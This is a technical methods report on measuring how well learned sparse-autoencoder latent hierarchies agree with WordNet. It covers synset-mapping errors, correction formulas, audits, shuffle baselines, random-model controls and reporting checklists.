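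Even with a perfect mapping to synsets, some correct links would count as wrong because WordNet is incomplete. In the 2016 competition, the team USAAR submitted a food hierarchy of 540 links, which had an F-score of 0.36 against WordNet's 1,576 links. That implies about 381 shared links and a precision of 0.71 (calculated here). An annotator then checked a sample of at most 100 of the team's other links and judged 81 percent of them correct. If the sample was representative, about 94 percent of the team's 540 links were correct.

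Latent hierarchies may also use a looser relation than WordNet does. Grandien and colleagues count the link from tennis to tennis racket as a valid specialisation, although a racket is not a kind of tennis. In one of their learned hierarchies, a latent for "pool" sits above latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The link to billiards fails if the parent is mapped to the body of water, and the other two links fail if it is mapped to the game. No choice of synset can fix this, because the hierarchy groups these latents by the word "pool" rather than by its meaning.

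Sometimes both the label and the links are wrong. An automatic naming method labelled another parent latent "asheville", although the latent fired mainly on images of birds flying against open sky. Its children included latents for the moon, plants and birds, which had little to do with one another. Correcting the label to "bird" would remove the naming error but leave most of the links wrong. The agreement score alone would not show which kind of error caused the failures.

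The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Besides the F-score for links, the 2016 competition used a measure of how similarly two hierarchies group their terms. It cuts both hierarchies at each level and counts pairs of terms:

$$B_i = \frac{n_{11}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{11}+n_{01})}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs grouped together in both hierarchies, $n_{10}$ the number grouped together only in the submitted one, and $n_{01}$ the number grouped together only in the reference. The overall measure is a weighted average of $B_i$ over the levels. A baseline that linked terms such as "science" and "network science" by spelling had the highest average F-score, 0.33, but scored only 0.01 for grouping. The QASSIT team had the best grouping score, 0.40, with an F-score of 0.22.

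### Random errors

In the simplest model of mapping error, each latent has probability $a$ of receiving the right synset. Let $q$ be the hierarchy's precision if every synset were right, and let $r$ be the probability that a link agrees with WordNet by chance when at least one of its synsets is wrong.

Both synsets are right with probability $a \times a$, and the link then agrees with probability $q$. In the remaining cases, which have probability $1 - a^2$, it agrees with probability $r$. The observed precision is therefore

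$$Q = a^2 q + (1 - a^2)\, r$$

For example, suppose that 80 percent of synsets are right, that 90 percent of links would agree with a perfect mapping, and that links with a wrong synset agree 5 percent of the time. Then

$$Q = 0.64 \times 0.9 + 0.36 \times 0.05 = 0.594$$

A hierarchy that agrees almost completely with WordNet would appear to agree on only three in five links. The next table repeats the calculation for other accuracies and for a much worse hierarchy, again with invented values and $r = 0.05$.

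| Mapping accuracy | Links with both synsets right | Observed precision if the true value is 0.9 | Observed precision if the true value is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The difference between the two hierarchies also shrinks, from 0.40 with a perfect mapping to about 0.26 at 80 percent accuracy. A poor mapping therefore makes a real improvement in a hierarchy harder to detect.

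Comparisons between dictionaries are even riskier, because one dictionary may be easier to map than another. Suppose hierarchy A has a true precision of 0.9 and a mapping accuracy of 0.8, while hierarchy B has a true precision of 0.8 and a mapping accuracy of 0.9. A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.66, so the less precise hierarchy gets the higher agreement score.

Some research on taxonomies scores chains of three concepts (a parent, its child and its grandchild) instead of single links. At 80 percent mapping accuracy, all three synsets would be right in only 51 percent of chains.

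The formula depends on several assumptions:

- A latent's synset is equally likely to be right whether or not the synset at the other end of the link is right.
- Links that truly agree with WordNet are no easier to map than links that don't.
- A link with a wrong synset agrees equally often whether the mistake is at the parent, the child or both.
- Every link counts, including those where parent and child have the same synset.

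Real mappings probably violate all of these assumptions except the last, which the researcher controls. For instance, a latent that fires on noisy text may be hard to label and also have meaningless links. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much mapping errors distort the agreement score.

### Correcting for mapping errors

If $a$ and $r$ are known, rearranging the formula gives the true precision:

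$$q = r + \frac{Q - r}{a^2}$$

With $Q = 0.594$, $a = 0.8$ and $r = 0.05$, the correction gives 0.9. In practice, people estimate $a$ by checking a sample of latents, and the correction magnifies any error in that estimate.

Suppose researchers check 200 latents and find 160 correctly mapped. The estimate of $a$ is 0.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.745 to 0.855. The corrected precision is 0.79 at the upper end of the interval and 1.03, which is impossible, at the lower end. Checking 200 latents therefore only places the hierarchy's true precision between 0.79 and 1. Narrowing the range to about 0.05 on either side of 0.9 would require checking about 1,100 latents (calculated here).

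Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in $Q$ and $r$. If $r$ were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the corrected precision would be 0.84 instead of 0.90. Reporting a range of plausible values is therefore better than replacing the observed score with a single corrected one.

The correction also fails if errors at the two ends of a link tend to occur together. A parent and child often fire on similar text, so a passage that confuses the labeller about one may cause trouble with the other. If $\phi$ is the correlation between the two being right, the share of links with both synsets right is

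$$a^2 + \phi\, a(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.3$, this is 0.69 instead of 0.64. The observed precision rises to 0.63, and a correction that assumes independence gives 0.96, although the true value is 0.90.

### When a correlation shrinks by the same factor

Random errors can affect the correlation of distances in much the same way. Let $X$ be the distance between two latents in the learned hierarchy, $Y$ the distance between their correct synsets and $Y'$ the distance between the synsets they actually receive. If both synsets are right, $Y' = Y$. Suppose that otherwise $Y'$ is unrelated to $X$, and that errors are equally likely at every distance. The covariance then shrinks by the share of pairs with both synsets right:

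$$\text{Cov}(X, Y') = a^2\, \text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. It therefore shrinks by exactly $a^2$ if the errors leave the standard deviation of the WordNet distances unchanged:

$$\text{Corr}(X, Y') = a^2\, \text{Corr}(X, Y)$$

That would happen if, for instance, wrong distances had the same mean and variance as correct ones. This is roughly true if the mapping shuffles synsets among the mislabelled latents. With $a = 0.8$, a true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as 0.32.

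Errors that send latents to remote parts of WordNet shrink the correlation further. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the correct distances, and $m$ and $\tau^2$ those of the wrong ones. The observed variance is

$$\text{Var}(Y') = a^2\sigma^2 + (1-a^2)\tau^2 + a^2(1-a^2)(\mu - m)^2$$

If the correct and wrong distances each have a standard deviation of 3 steps, and the wrong distances are 4 steps longer on average, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.27 instead of 0.32.

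Mapping a latent to a nearby synset affects the agreement score much less than mapping it to an unrelated one. If a latent for dogs maps to canine, its WordNet distance to any other synset changes by at most one step. If it maps to wolf, the distance changes by at most two. Dividing the observed correlation by $a^2$, where $a$ is the fraction of latents mapped correctly, would then overstate the true correlation, because mapping the latent to wolf lowers $a$ as much as mapping it to an unrelated synset.

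### One wrong parent affects many links

The formula for $Q$ gives an average, and real scores can be far from it because assigning the wrong synset to a parent affects all of that parent's links. In Grandien and colleagues' test of Muchane and colleagues' architecture, each of 361 parents had exactly 16 children, so one such error would affect 16 links.

For one such parent, let $S$ be the share of its 16 links with both synsets right. With $a = 0.8$, $S$ averages 0.64, as before. If all 17 synsets are independently right or wrong, its variance is

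$$\text{Var}(S) = a\left(a^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{16}\right) - a^4 \approx 0.110$$

so its standard deviation is 0.33. If the 16 links were independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.12:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{16}} = 0.12$$

The value is larger mainly because there is a 20 percent chance that the parent is wrong, and a wrong parent sets $S$ to zero. In this respect, 16 links from one parent are equivalent to only about two independent links.

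Averaging over many parents reduces the problem but does not remove it. Across all 361 parents and 5,776 links, the standard deviation of the share is about 1.7 percentage points, whereas treating the links as independent would give 0.6 (calculated here).

Luck in mapping parents affects the score more when some parents have many more children than others. In Grandien and colleagues' TopK graph, about 225 parents had 13 children on average, with a standard deviation of about 19. (This must be the variation between parents, although a note in the paper describes it as variation between training runs, because the averages of those runs differ by only about 1.) With $a = 0.8$, the share of links with both synsets right would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, instead of the 0.9 expected if links were independent. Luck in mapping the largest parents could move that share by 7 points in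 either direction. This calculation ignores children with several parents, which would make the links even more dependent on each other.

Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole families (a parent and all its links) rather than individual links. Every parent with many links is also worth checking by hand, since one correction can repair dozens of links.

### Near misses and distant errors

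The number of links an error breaks depends on where the wrong synset lies. Suppose L2, whose correct synset is dog, had another child that fired only on "beagle". The next table, calculated for this report, shows how assigning L2 to different synsets affects the links above and below it.

| Synset assigned to L2 | Wu-Palmer similarity to dog | Link from carnivore to L2 | Link from L2 to beagle |
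|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | agrees | agrees |
| hunting dog | 0.97 | agrees | agrees |
| canine | 0.96 | agrees | agrees |
| wolf | 0.93 | agrees | fails |
| carnivore | 0.92 | same synset | agrees |
| dog, meaning a frankfurter | 0.18 | fails | fails |

Mapping L2 to hunting dog or canine is wrong, but both links still hold. Mapping it to wolf breaks only the link below it, because a wolf is a carnivore but a beagle is not a wolf. This mistake therefore matters more for a latent with many children than for one with none. Choosing the wrong sense of the word breaks both links.

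Zhang and colleagues' parsing experiments include near and distant errors on words missing from the training data. A conventional parser, which outputs a word and a sense number, labeled the falcon called a hobby as the spare-time activity, which has a similarity of 0.09 to the correct meaning. A second parser, trained on codes for positions in WordNet, labeled it as a big cat, with a similarity of 0.67. For "Scrabble", the second parser output chess, with a similarity of 0.90.

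Mapping Scrabble to chess would preserve its link from board game. But mapping the falcon to big cat would break its link from bird, as would mapping it to the spare-time activity. High similarity therefore does not guarantee that a link survives. Partial credit also changed which parser scored higher on ordinary English test sentences. The conventional parser led 87.4 to 86.6 with exact matching, but the second parser led 91.8 to 89.4 with partial credit. The differences are small, but two mapping studies could reach opposite conclusions if each reported only one of these measures.

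Near misses also make the correction for random errors too large. Suppose again that $a = 0.8$ and $q = 0.9$. When only the child is wrong, 60 percent of true links survive, because the wrong synset is often still below the parent. When only the parent is wrong, 30 percent survive. If false links stay false and links with two wrong synsets agree 5 percent of the time, the observed precision is

$$0.64 \times 0.9 + 0.16 \times 0.9 \times (0.6 + 0.3) + 0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.71$$

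Correcting this with $r = 0.05$ would give an impossible precision of 1.08. A corrected value above 1 can therefore come from a value of $r$ that is too low, as well as from a small sample of checked latents.

### Errors that raise the score

The formula for random errors also shows when a bad mapping improves the score. Subtracting $q$ from both sides gives

$$Q - q = (1 - a^2)(r - q)$$

The observed precision is too high when links with a wrong synset agree with WordNet more often than the hierarchy's links truly do. This rarely happens with random errors, because $r$ is small, but it can happen if the synset assignment uses information about the hierarchy.

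Mapping errors can raise the agreement score when the labeller, whether a person or a language model, sees the parent latent's label while choosing the child's. If the parent is called "animal", the labeller may resolve doubts by choosing an animal synset for the child. Suppose that half of the links would agree with a perfect mapping, that each synset is independently right 80 percent of the time, and that 60 percent of links with a wrong synset agree because of such choices. The score is then 0.54, slightly above the true value of 0.50. For a nearly meaningless hierarchy with a true value of 0.05, the score would be 0.25, five times too high.

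Wittenmayer and colleagues use parent-child links to refine the names of latents. This may well produce better names, since the parent is often informative, but the links can't then serve as an independent test. Labellers should see the latents in random order, without their parents or children.

A similar problem arises when a system takes its links from the resource used to score them. In the 2015 competition, the team LT3 looked up relations in WordNet. It scored far higher on grouping than the other teams for the three WordNet hierarchies it entered, but another team led on the hierarchies built from other sources. This suggests that the lookups helped, though LT3 also used web text and may have had other advantages. In 2016, the team JUNLP took relations from a resource that includes WordNet, but kept only those sourced from Wikipedia to avoid reusing relations from the reference hierarchies.

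Leaving difficult latents without a synset can raise the score even if every assigned synset is right. In the earlier example of a dictionary with concrete and abstract latents, 30 percent of links joined concrete latents, but those links made up 91 percent of the links that could be scored. If 90 percent of concrete links and 30 percent of the others agreed with WordNet, precision would be 0.48 over all links but 0.85 over the scored links. Checking the assigned synsets would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

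Assigning each latent the lowest common hypernym of its words can guarantee a good score, whatever the words mean. Suppose WordNet were a tree, every word had one fixed synset, and a parent latent's words included all of its child's words. The parent's synset would then be at or above all of the child's words. In a tree, the synsets at or above all of the child's words lie on a single path, and the child's own synset is the lowest of them. The parent's synset must therefore be the same as the child's or an ancestor of it, so the link either agrees with WordNet or is a tie.

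For instance, a parent latent might fire on "dog", "cage" and "winter", and its child on "dog" and "cage". The rule assigns *entity* to the parent and *whole* to the child. *Entity* is an ancestor of *whole* in WordNet, so the link counts as correct even though it is meaningless.

Hierarchies built from co-activation come close to meeting the condition. Grandien and colleagues, for example, required the parent to be active for at least 90 percent of the child's total activation. On text, most of the child's words would then usually be among the parent's. In the six-latent example, no parent shares a word with its child, so the guarantee does not apply.

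A hierarchy of random words shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all nouns are under physical entity and half are under abstraction. Each parent latent fires on ten random nouns, and its child fires on two of them. The parent's nouns almost always come from both halves, so the parent maps to entity. About half of the time, the child's two nouns come from the same half, so the child maps to a synset below entity and the link agrees. Otherwise, the child also maps to entity and the link is a tie. Ancestor precision is therefore about 50 percent if ties count as wrong and 100 percent if the researcher drops them.

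Some WordNet synsets have more than one hypernym, which weakens the guarantee slightly. A set of words can have two lowest common hypernyms with neither above the other, so the rule may give the child a synset that is not below its parent's. Covering only 80 percent of each latent's words weakens the guarantee further, since parent and child may leave out different words. But neither makes the score independent of the word overlap that created the links. It is safer to assign synsets from evidence the hierarchy did not use, such as explanations written from a separate collection of text, and to choose a rule that doesn't automatically give latents with more words a more general synset.

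## Checking the mapping and reporting the comparison

Six checks help show whether an agreement score reflects the hierarchy or the mapping. A human audit and a comparison of two mappings involve only the synsets, so they should come before any scoring.

### Auditing a sample by hand

A blind audit measures how many latents have the wrong synset and which mistakes are common. The auditor sees passages that activate a latent, but not its parent, children or explanation, and is not told which synset the pipeline chose. The auditor then picks from a shuffled list of the assigned synset, its direct hypernym, a sibling, another sense of the same word and "none". If the right synset is missing from the list, the auditor can name it.

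Some latents should have no synset because they have no single meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a test that can identify them before the auditor sees any synsets. A judge reads five snippets, four of which activate the latent, and tries to find the fifth. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65 percent. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

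The authors did the judging themselves. Two judges' scores on 40 latents correlated at 0.87, though each judge saw only three to five sets of snippets per latent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. A language model could therefore screen a large sample, but it shouldn't replace a second human judge.

The passages should cover the whole activation range, as they should for writing explanations. In one variant of the test, all five snippets activated the same latent, four very strongly and one very weakly. Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51 percent of the time, so weak activations often differ recognisably from strong ones.

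A simple random sample would contain too few parents. Of 200 latents drawn from the TopK graph in Grandien and colleagues' study, only about 21 would be parents, although mistakes on parents affect the most links. It is better to sample equal numbers of parents and other latents, with both rare and frequent latents in each group. Suppose the audit finds that 60 percent of parents and 82 percent of the others have the right synset. Weighting these figures by group size gives an overall mapping accuracy of 80 percent. If errors are independent and the children are not parents themselves, both synsets are right for only 49 percent of links (0.60 × 0.82). Squaring the overall accuracy would overestimate this share at 64 percent.

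### Comparing two mappings

A second mapping based on different evidence can reveal errors in the first. Sense-labelled text and projection make a good pair, because one uses the inputs that activate a latent and the other uses the weights. Explanations and lists of activating words are less independent because they often come from the same passages, so an unrepresentative sample can distort both.

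If two methods make independent errors and rarely choose the same wrong synset, they agree at a rate equal to the product of their accuracies. With three methods, the pairwise agreement rates $p_{12}$, $p_{13}$ and $p_{23}$ are enough to estimate the accuracy of each:

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{p_{12}\, p_{13}}{p_{23}}}$$

For example, agreement rates of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 imply accuracies of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. If two methods share a mistake, such as always taking WordNet's first sense of "crane", the formula overestimates the accuracy of both. The audit checks these estimates.

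Two mappings of a latent can differ and both be correct, because some latents respond to one concept and promote another. Computing the agreement score with each mapping shows whether the differences affect the result.

### Shuffling the synsets and rewiring the links

Shuffling synsets among latents while keeping the hierarchy's links fixed shows what score the hierarchy would get by chance. If the shuffle can swap synsets between any two latents, this baseline is too easy to beat, because many parent latents receive very specific synsets. The shuffle should therefore swap synsets only between latents that fire at similar frequencies and whose synsets are at similar depths in WordNet.

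In the six-latent example, three of the four links (75 percent) agree when L5 maps to bird and L4 maps to dog. When the synsets are shuffled freely among the latents, agreement averages 13 percent. The average rises to 38 percent (calculated here) when shuffling is restricted to depth bands, so that carnivore and bird can swap only with each other and the four more specific synsets only among themselves. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from placing general synsets above specific ones, regardless of which synsets they are.

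For $B$ shuffles with scores $Q_b$, the probability of doing at least as well as the observed score $Q$ by chance is approximately

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } Q_b \ge Q}{1 + B}$$

One in eight of the banded shuffles equals the observed 75 percent, so four links are too few to distinguish this hierarchy from luck.

The banded shuffle also reveals the flaw in the hierarchy of random words described earlier, in which every parent maps to entity. Exchanging synsets within bands leaves its score at 50 percent, so the specific links contribute nothing to the score. The same flaw could go unnoticed if the parents had more varied synsets, because shuffling would then lower the score by breaking the word overlap that guarantees agreement.

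Ancestor precision has no fixed chance level, and its chance baseline can be well above zero, so every hierarchy needs its own shuffles. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a similar control for written explanations of image latents in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. When they shuffled the captions of image patches, the average explanation score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, close to the chance level of zero for their score, which is a correlation.

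Rewiring the links while keeping the mapping fixed tests whether it matters which child belongs to which parent. Each step picks two links at random and exchanges their children, rejecting any exchange that creates a loop or a duplicate link. After many steps, every latent still has the same number of parents and children. Moving latents around the graph would only repeat the synset shuffle, because both change which synset occupies each position. If rewiring barely changes the score, the score may come from a few large parents with synsets so general that almost any child would agree with them. In the six-latent example, the nine possible arrangements, including the original, average 44 percent, and two of them reach 75 percent.

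### Random models and random dictionaries

Repeating the whole pipeline on an untrained model shows how much agreement requires no learning by the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a later version of the study of untrained models mentioned earlier, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

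- the model's original weights, before any training
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained token embeddings and unembeddings kept

In the largest model, explanations of latents from the trained and random versions had similar fuzzing scores. The gap was clearer in smaller models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred.

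Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, where latents tended to fire on one token or a few. A latent that fires only on "dog" is easy to map, so mapping accuracy could be high even in an untrained model. A latent for carnivores, however, has to fire on several words. The comparison should therefore use the final agreement score, ideally with separate results for latents that fire on one word and those that fire on several.

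Keeping the trained embeddings gives a stricter baseline, because word vectors already reflect distances in WordNet, as the work on word co-occurrence showed. If a trained model beats this baseline, the improvement comes from the layers above the embeddings.

One can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed the decoder directions at random values, fixed the encoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from random starting points. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for explanation quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when individual latents had to identify known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used latents to edit facts in the model.

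These baselines test different methods of mapping latents to WordNet. If the decoder directions are random and fixed, projecting them onto synset word lists should do no better than chance, so a score similar to that of trained directions would point to a flaw in the method. Mapping latents by the words that activate them could still produce sensible synsets, because the encoder is trained. The baseline that lets the decoder directions move slightly is a weaker control, since each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. Neither study compared hierarchies with WordNet, so we don't know how high a random dictionary would score.

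### Adding errors to a correct hierarchy

To test the scoring program, one can link synsets as WordNet does and treat each as a correctly mapped latent. Ancestor precision should then be 100 percent. A lower score means the program has a fault, such as a missing link from domestic animal to dog.

Replacing a known share of the synsets then shows how sensitive the score is to mapping errors. The replacements should resemble the mistakes found in the audit. With 20 percent of synsets wrong, ancestor precision falls to about 66 percent if the replacements are unrelated, and to about 79 percent if they are near misses with the survival rates assumed in the last section (calculated here). A graph with the same shape as the learned one also shows how much a few large families affect the result.

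This test assumes that the dictionary has a latent for every concept, which may be far from true. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in text, a TopK autoencoder recovered 43 percent of all the directions and three other types recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Yet all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. If language models behave similarly, many specific synsets will have no latent, however good the mapping is.

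### Putting an interval on the score

The audit measures how often synsets are wrong, but not what the score would be if they were right. One way to estimate that score is to draw many plausible mappings and score each one. Each latent's synset should be drawn from that latent's own row of the association matrix, because replacing some synsets at random would add new errors to the existing ones and usually make the interval of scores too low.

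1. For each latent, list the five highest-scoring synsets and "none". Use the audit to convert their scores into probabilities, so that candidates with a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time.
2. Draw a new sample of audited latents, with replacement, from each group in the audit, and repeat the conversion. If two auditors disagreed, pick one of their answers at random.
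3. Draw one candidate for each latent according to its probabilities. For audited latents, use the auditor's answer.
4. Draw families (a parent and all its links), with replacement, until there are as many as in the learned hierarchy.
5. Compute the agreement score and the coverage of links.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 2,000 times. Report the median score and the range containing the middle 95 percent.

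Suppose that in the six-latent example, L5 has a 60 percent probability of mapping to bird and 40 percent to machine, while L4 has a 70 percent probability of mapping to dog and 30 percent to terrier. The synsets for the other latents are certain. If we leave out steps 2 and 4, all four links agree in 18 percent of draws, three agree in 54 percent and two agree in 28 percent. The interval therefore runs from 50 to 100 percent.

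Unlike the correction formula in the last section, this procedure doesn't require a guess about how often wrong synsets agree by chance. But it assumes that the uncertainty about a parent is independent of the uncertainty about its child, and it leaves out variation between training runs. Training several autoencoders with different random seeds would show how large that variation is.

### Why results should be split by frequency

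Zhang and colleagues' hypernym-pair test shows how much a single average can hide. For each latent, they found the smallest other latent that fires on at least 70 percent of the first latent's tokens, and called it the upper latent. A pair passed if the rules written for the two latents showed that the upper one covered the lower one but not the reverse. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay under a latent for news media.

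| Share of tokens on which the upper latent fires | Pairs tested | Lower latent's tokens accepted by the upper rule | Pairs that passed | Controls that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 81% | 70% | 0% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 54% | 32% | 0% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 23% | 3% | 0% |

In the controls, another latent of the same size replaced the upper latent. None of these pairs passed, so the size of the upper latent alone cannot explain the 70 percent pass rate. With only 40 pairs, however, the true rate could plausibly be between 55 and 82 percent (calculated here).

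The low rate for wide latents is harder to interpret. Their rules accepted few of the lower latents' tokens, but the lower latents' own rules accepted only 33 percent of the tokens they were meant to describe. Some of the pairs that failed may therefore be real hypernym pairs whose latents were poorly described.

Pooling the 114 pairs gives a pass rate of 36 percent. But 87 percent of all lower latents have an upper latent that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. Weighting the groups by their share of all lower latents gives an overall rate of about 7 to 12 percent (calculated here; it is a range because the split between the other two groups is unknown). A report could therefore give the pass rate as 70, 36 or about 10 percent from the same data.

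Researchers should report the WordNet agreement score, the number of links and the coverage separately for parent latents that fire on under 1 percent, 1 to 10 percent and over 10 percent of tokens. If they removed dense latents beforehand, they should report how many links those latents had. They should also give a chance baseline for each band, because parents that fire often tend to be mapped to general synsets.

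### Scoring a hierarchy without synsets

Grandien and colleagues test whether the latents in a hierarchy behave as general and specific concepts should, so they don't need to assign synsets. They set out seven requirements, with one measure for each. In the table, $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the activations of a parent and a child.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| A latent has an understandable meaning | Monosemanticity score, $s_m$ (defined below) |
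| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links with $s_m(p) < s_m(c)$ |
| A parent's children resemble one another | Average cosine between the children's image embeddings, each averaged over 20 top images |
| The parent fires when the child fires | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ |
| The parent fires at least as strongly as the child | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$ |
| When a parent fires, a child often fires too | $P(\text{at least one child fires} \mid a_p > 0)$ |
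| Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation between $a_p$ and the strongest child's activation, when at least one child fires |

The monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the latent:

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a(x_i)\,\tilde a(x_j)\,\text{sim}(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a(x_i)\,\tilde a(x_j)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of image $x_i$, and $\tilde a$ is the latent's activation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A latent for poodles should score higher than one for animals, because photographs of poodles look more alike.

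The study trained six types of autoencoder on image representations from three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. Five types needed a graph inferred from co-activation, while H-SAE, Muchane and colleagues' architecture, has a built-in one. These are the main results for CLIP:

| Type | What distinguishes it | Latents in the graph | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Standard design | 2,120 | Sensible groups, but children rarely fire with their parents |
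| EWG-SAE | Separate sparsity penalties for groups of latents | 974 | No meaningful improvement on TopK |
| ArchMSAE | Nested dictionaries of increasing size | 1,012 | Mostly abstract latents, with no clear order from general to specific |
| ActMSAE | Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | The deepest hierarchy, with children that fire more often with their parents |
| MP-SAE | Selects latents one at a time to explain what remains | 0 | No graph, despite the best reconstruction |
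| H-SAE | Built-in parents and children | 6,137 | Consistent co-activation, but little meaning in the links |

The trends were similar for the other two image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problems mainly to how the autoencoders were trained. Every type of autoencoder that produced a graph had many families with the soft absorption described earlier. The researchers suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent parent-child activations may be more useful than a sparser one without them.

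ActMSAE's hierarchy is deep, but some of its sibling latents may be duplicates. On CLIP, about 1,700 latents fired together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one. Such siblings make a family look coherent, but duplicates would probably receive the same synset in a WordNet mapping.

These measures need baselines too. On CLIP, the average similarity between latents chosen regardless of family was 0.58 to 0.65 for five SAE types and 0.85 for H-SAE. A sibling similarity of 0.85 would be well above the baseline for TopK but no better than chance for H-SAE. The co-activation measure is also partly circular for the inferred graphs, because the researchers kept only links that passed a co-activation threshold.

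To check the measures, Grandien and colleagues applied three of them to the class hierarchy of ImageNet-1k, using up to 1,000 images per class. The average monosemanticity score was 0.69, sibling similarity was 0.86, and the child scored as more specific than its parent in 94 percent of links, as mentioned earlier. They gave no random reference for sibling similarity in this test, so 0.86 is hard to interpret. They did not test the four activation measures, and they would have learned little from class membership, since every image of a dog is automatically an image of an animal.

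The 94 percent is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a parent combines $m$ equally large classes, with an average similarity of $w$ within classes and $b$ between them. Its monosemanticity score is approximately

$$s_m(p) = \frac{w}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) b$$

With four classes, $w = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$, the parent scores 0.55 and each child scores 0.70 (calculated here). A random group of four classes would also pass, because mixing different images lowers their average similarity. The measure can therefore detect a link that points the wrong way, but sibling similarity is needed to detect a parent whose children don't belong together.

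The monosemanticity score $s_m$ may also be a poor measure of whether people can understand a latent. Chiaburu and colleagues compared it with an explanation-based score across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, and found no clear correlation. In a small user study, the explanation-based score did correlate with people's results (0.62), but the study covered only two latents and 14 usable images. The autoencoders also worked on image patches and had much lower monosemanticity scores than those trained on whole images. The lack of correlation bears less directly on the use of $s_m$ to rank latents from general to specific.

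Measures like these can replace a WordNet comparison when the aim is to find absorption, inconsistent activations or links that point the wrong way. They involve no mapping error and can include concepts that WordNet lacks, but they cannot show that a parent latent means carnivore, for example, or distinguish a kind of thing from something associated with it. Someone still has to name the latents to answer those questions, and the measures can help decide beforehand which hierarchies are worth the effort.

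### What to report

Besides the settings fixed before scoring, another group would need the following to recompute the result:

- the model, layer, dictionary, sparsity level, training seeds and text sample
- every learned link, with the latent numbers, the direction and the rule that created it
- each latent's synset identifier or "none", with the other candidates and their scores
- the prompts, model versions and passages used for mapping, and whether the mapping used any information from the links
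- the audit sample, its groups and weights, each auditor's answers and their rate of agreement
- the score's formula, including its treatment of ties, unmapped latents and multiple hypernyms
- the number of links, coverage, score and chance baseline for each frequency band
- the limits of the shuffling bands, the number of shuffles and rewirings, and the results for random models or dictionaries
- the resampling code, its random seed and the final interval
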